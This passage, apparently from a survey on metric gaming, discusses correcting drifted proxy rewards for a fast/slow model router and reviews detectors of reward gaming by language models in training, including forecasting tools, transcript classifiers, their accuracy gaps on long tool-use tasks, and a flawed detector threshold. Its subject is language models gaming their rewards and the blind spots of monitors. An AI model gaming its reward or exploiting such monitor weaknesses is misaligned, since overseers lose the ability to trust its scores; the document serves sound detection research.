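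If the proxy has drifted, deleting the logs would waste good data, because the recorded requests and routes are accurate. The operator can instead give more weight to the errors users noticed, as the insurer could with complaints. Counting each noticed error on a hard request five times is enough to keep hard requests going to the slow model. She should check the corrected rewards against fresh grades before restarting the loop, because users may now notice a different share of errors.

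Sadeghian and colleagues also use different retraining rules depending on what caused the rollback. After a rollback due to corrupted data, their system does not retrain until it has received 200 clean cases in a row or a time limit expires. After a rollback due to poor accuracy, it can retrain early if performance becomes much worse. The evidence for this design is thin. On the data stream built to test corruption, the system rolled back but still performed worse than policies that simply retrained. On another stream, which the researchers added after seeing earlier results, the separate rules let the system start adapting again, whereas a single waiting period did not.

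### Automatic detectors of metric gaming

Several researchers proposed automatic detectors in 2026. The most realistic tests used actual training runs, though of language models rather than routers. *SimHack* (2026) uses 325 runs on coding problems to predict, before a planned run begins, when the model will start gaming its reward. Its predictions were more accurate than estimates from five real runs with the same settings. Reordering the training problems or removing risky ones based on these predictions delayed the start of gaming by 96.6 percent. A router team could use such a forecast to choose safer settings, but few teams have hundreds of comparable runs to build one from.

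Sahoo and Shenk calculated two warning signs from their legal training run after it had finished. One was the rolling correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which hovered around zero, with no clear drop to set off an alarm. The other was the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in true reward, with both on a common scale, and it rose noisily to about 1.1. Calculating either sign requires the true reward for a steady stream of answers, and an operator who has that can watch whether the true reward falls.

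Wang, Hao and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches training logs for the point where gaming begins. They tested it on the runs with planted bonuses, where they could work out a reference starting point. This makes the test fairer than one on an ambiguous real case. But each run had only one planted bias, and real feedback can have several at once.

Other detectors read finished transcripts. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models could identify gaming in 5,021 stored examples. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.962, meaning it would rate a random gamed example as more suspicious than a random clean one about 96 percent of the time. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long tool-use tasks than on the other sources.

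Even a good transcript detector would raise many false alarms where gaming is rare. Suppose it catches 90 percent of gamed answers and wrongly flags 3.5 percent of clean ones, and 1 percent of 100,000 answers are gamed. It would flag 900 gamed answers and 3,465 clean ones, so only about a fifth of its alarms would be correct. The detector would also miss the fault in the fast-and-slow example, because the fast model answers every question as well as it can and no single transcript shows that the choice of model was wrong.

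*Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a "Goodhart detector" for a system that routes tasks among AI agents. The detector raises an alarm if judge models disagree, if their confidence exceeds their accuracy by more than 0.15, if scores rise much faster than a predicted reward, or if the system keeps choosing similar teams of agents. Bhardwaj gives default settings but reports no test of whether the detector catches gaming. A small test of the system's self-improvement loop found no significant gain.

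At least one of the settings appears to be wrong. The detector treats low entropy as a sign that judges disagree, but under the formula given for their votes, entropy is zero when all five judges agree and 0.67 when they split three to two. With a threshold of 0.3, the alarm would sound only when the judges were unanimous. An operator can catch such mistakes before relying on a detector by running it on old logs with a known fault and on logs from normal weeks.
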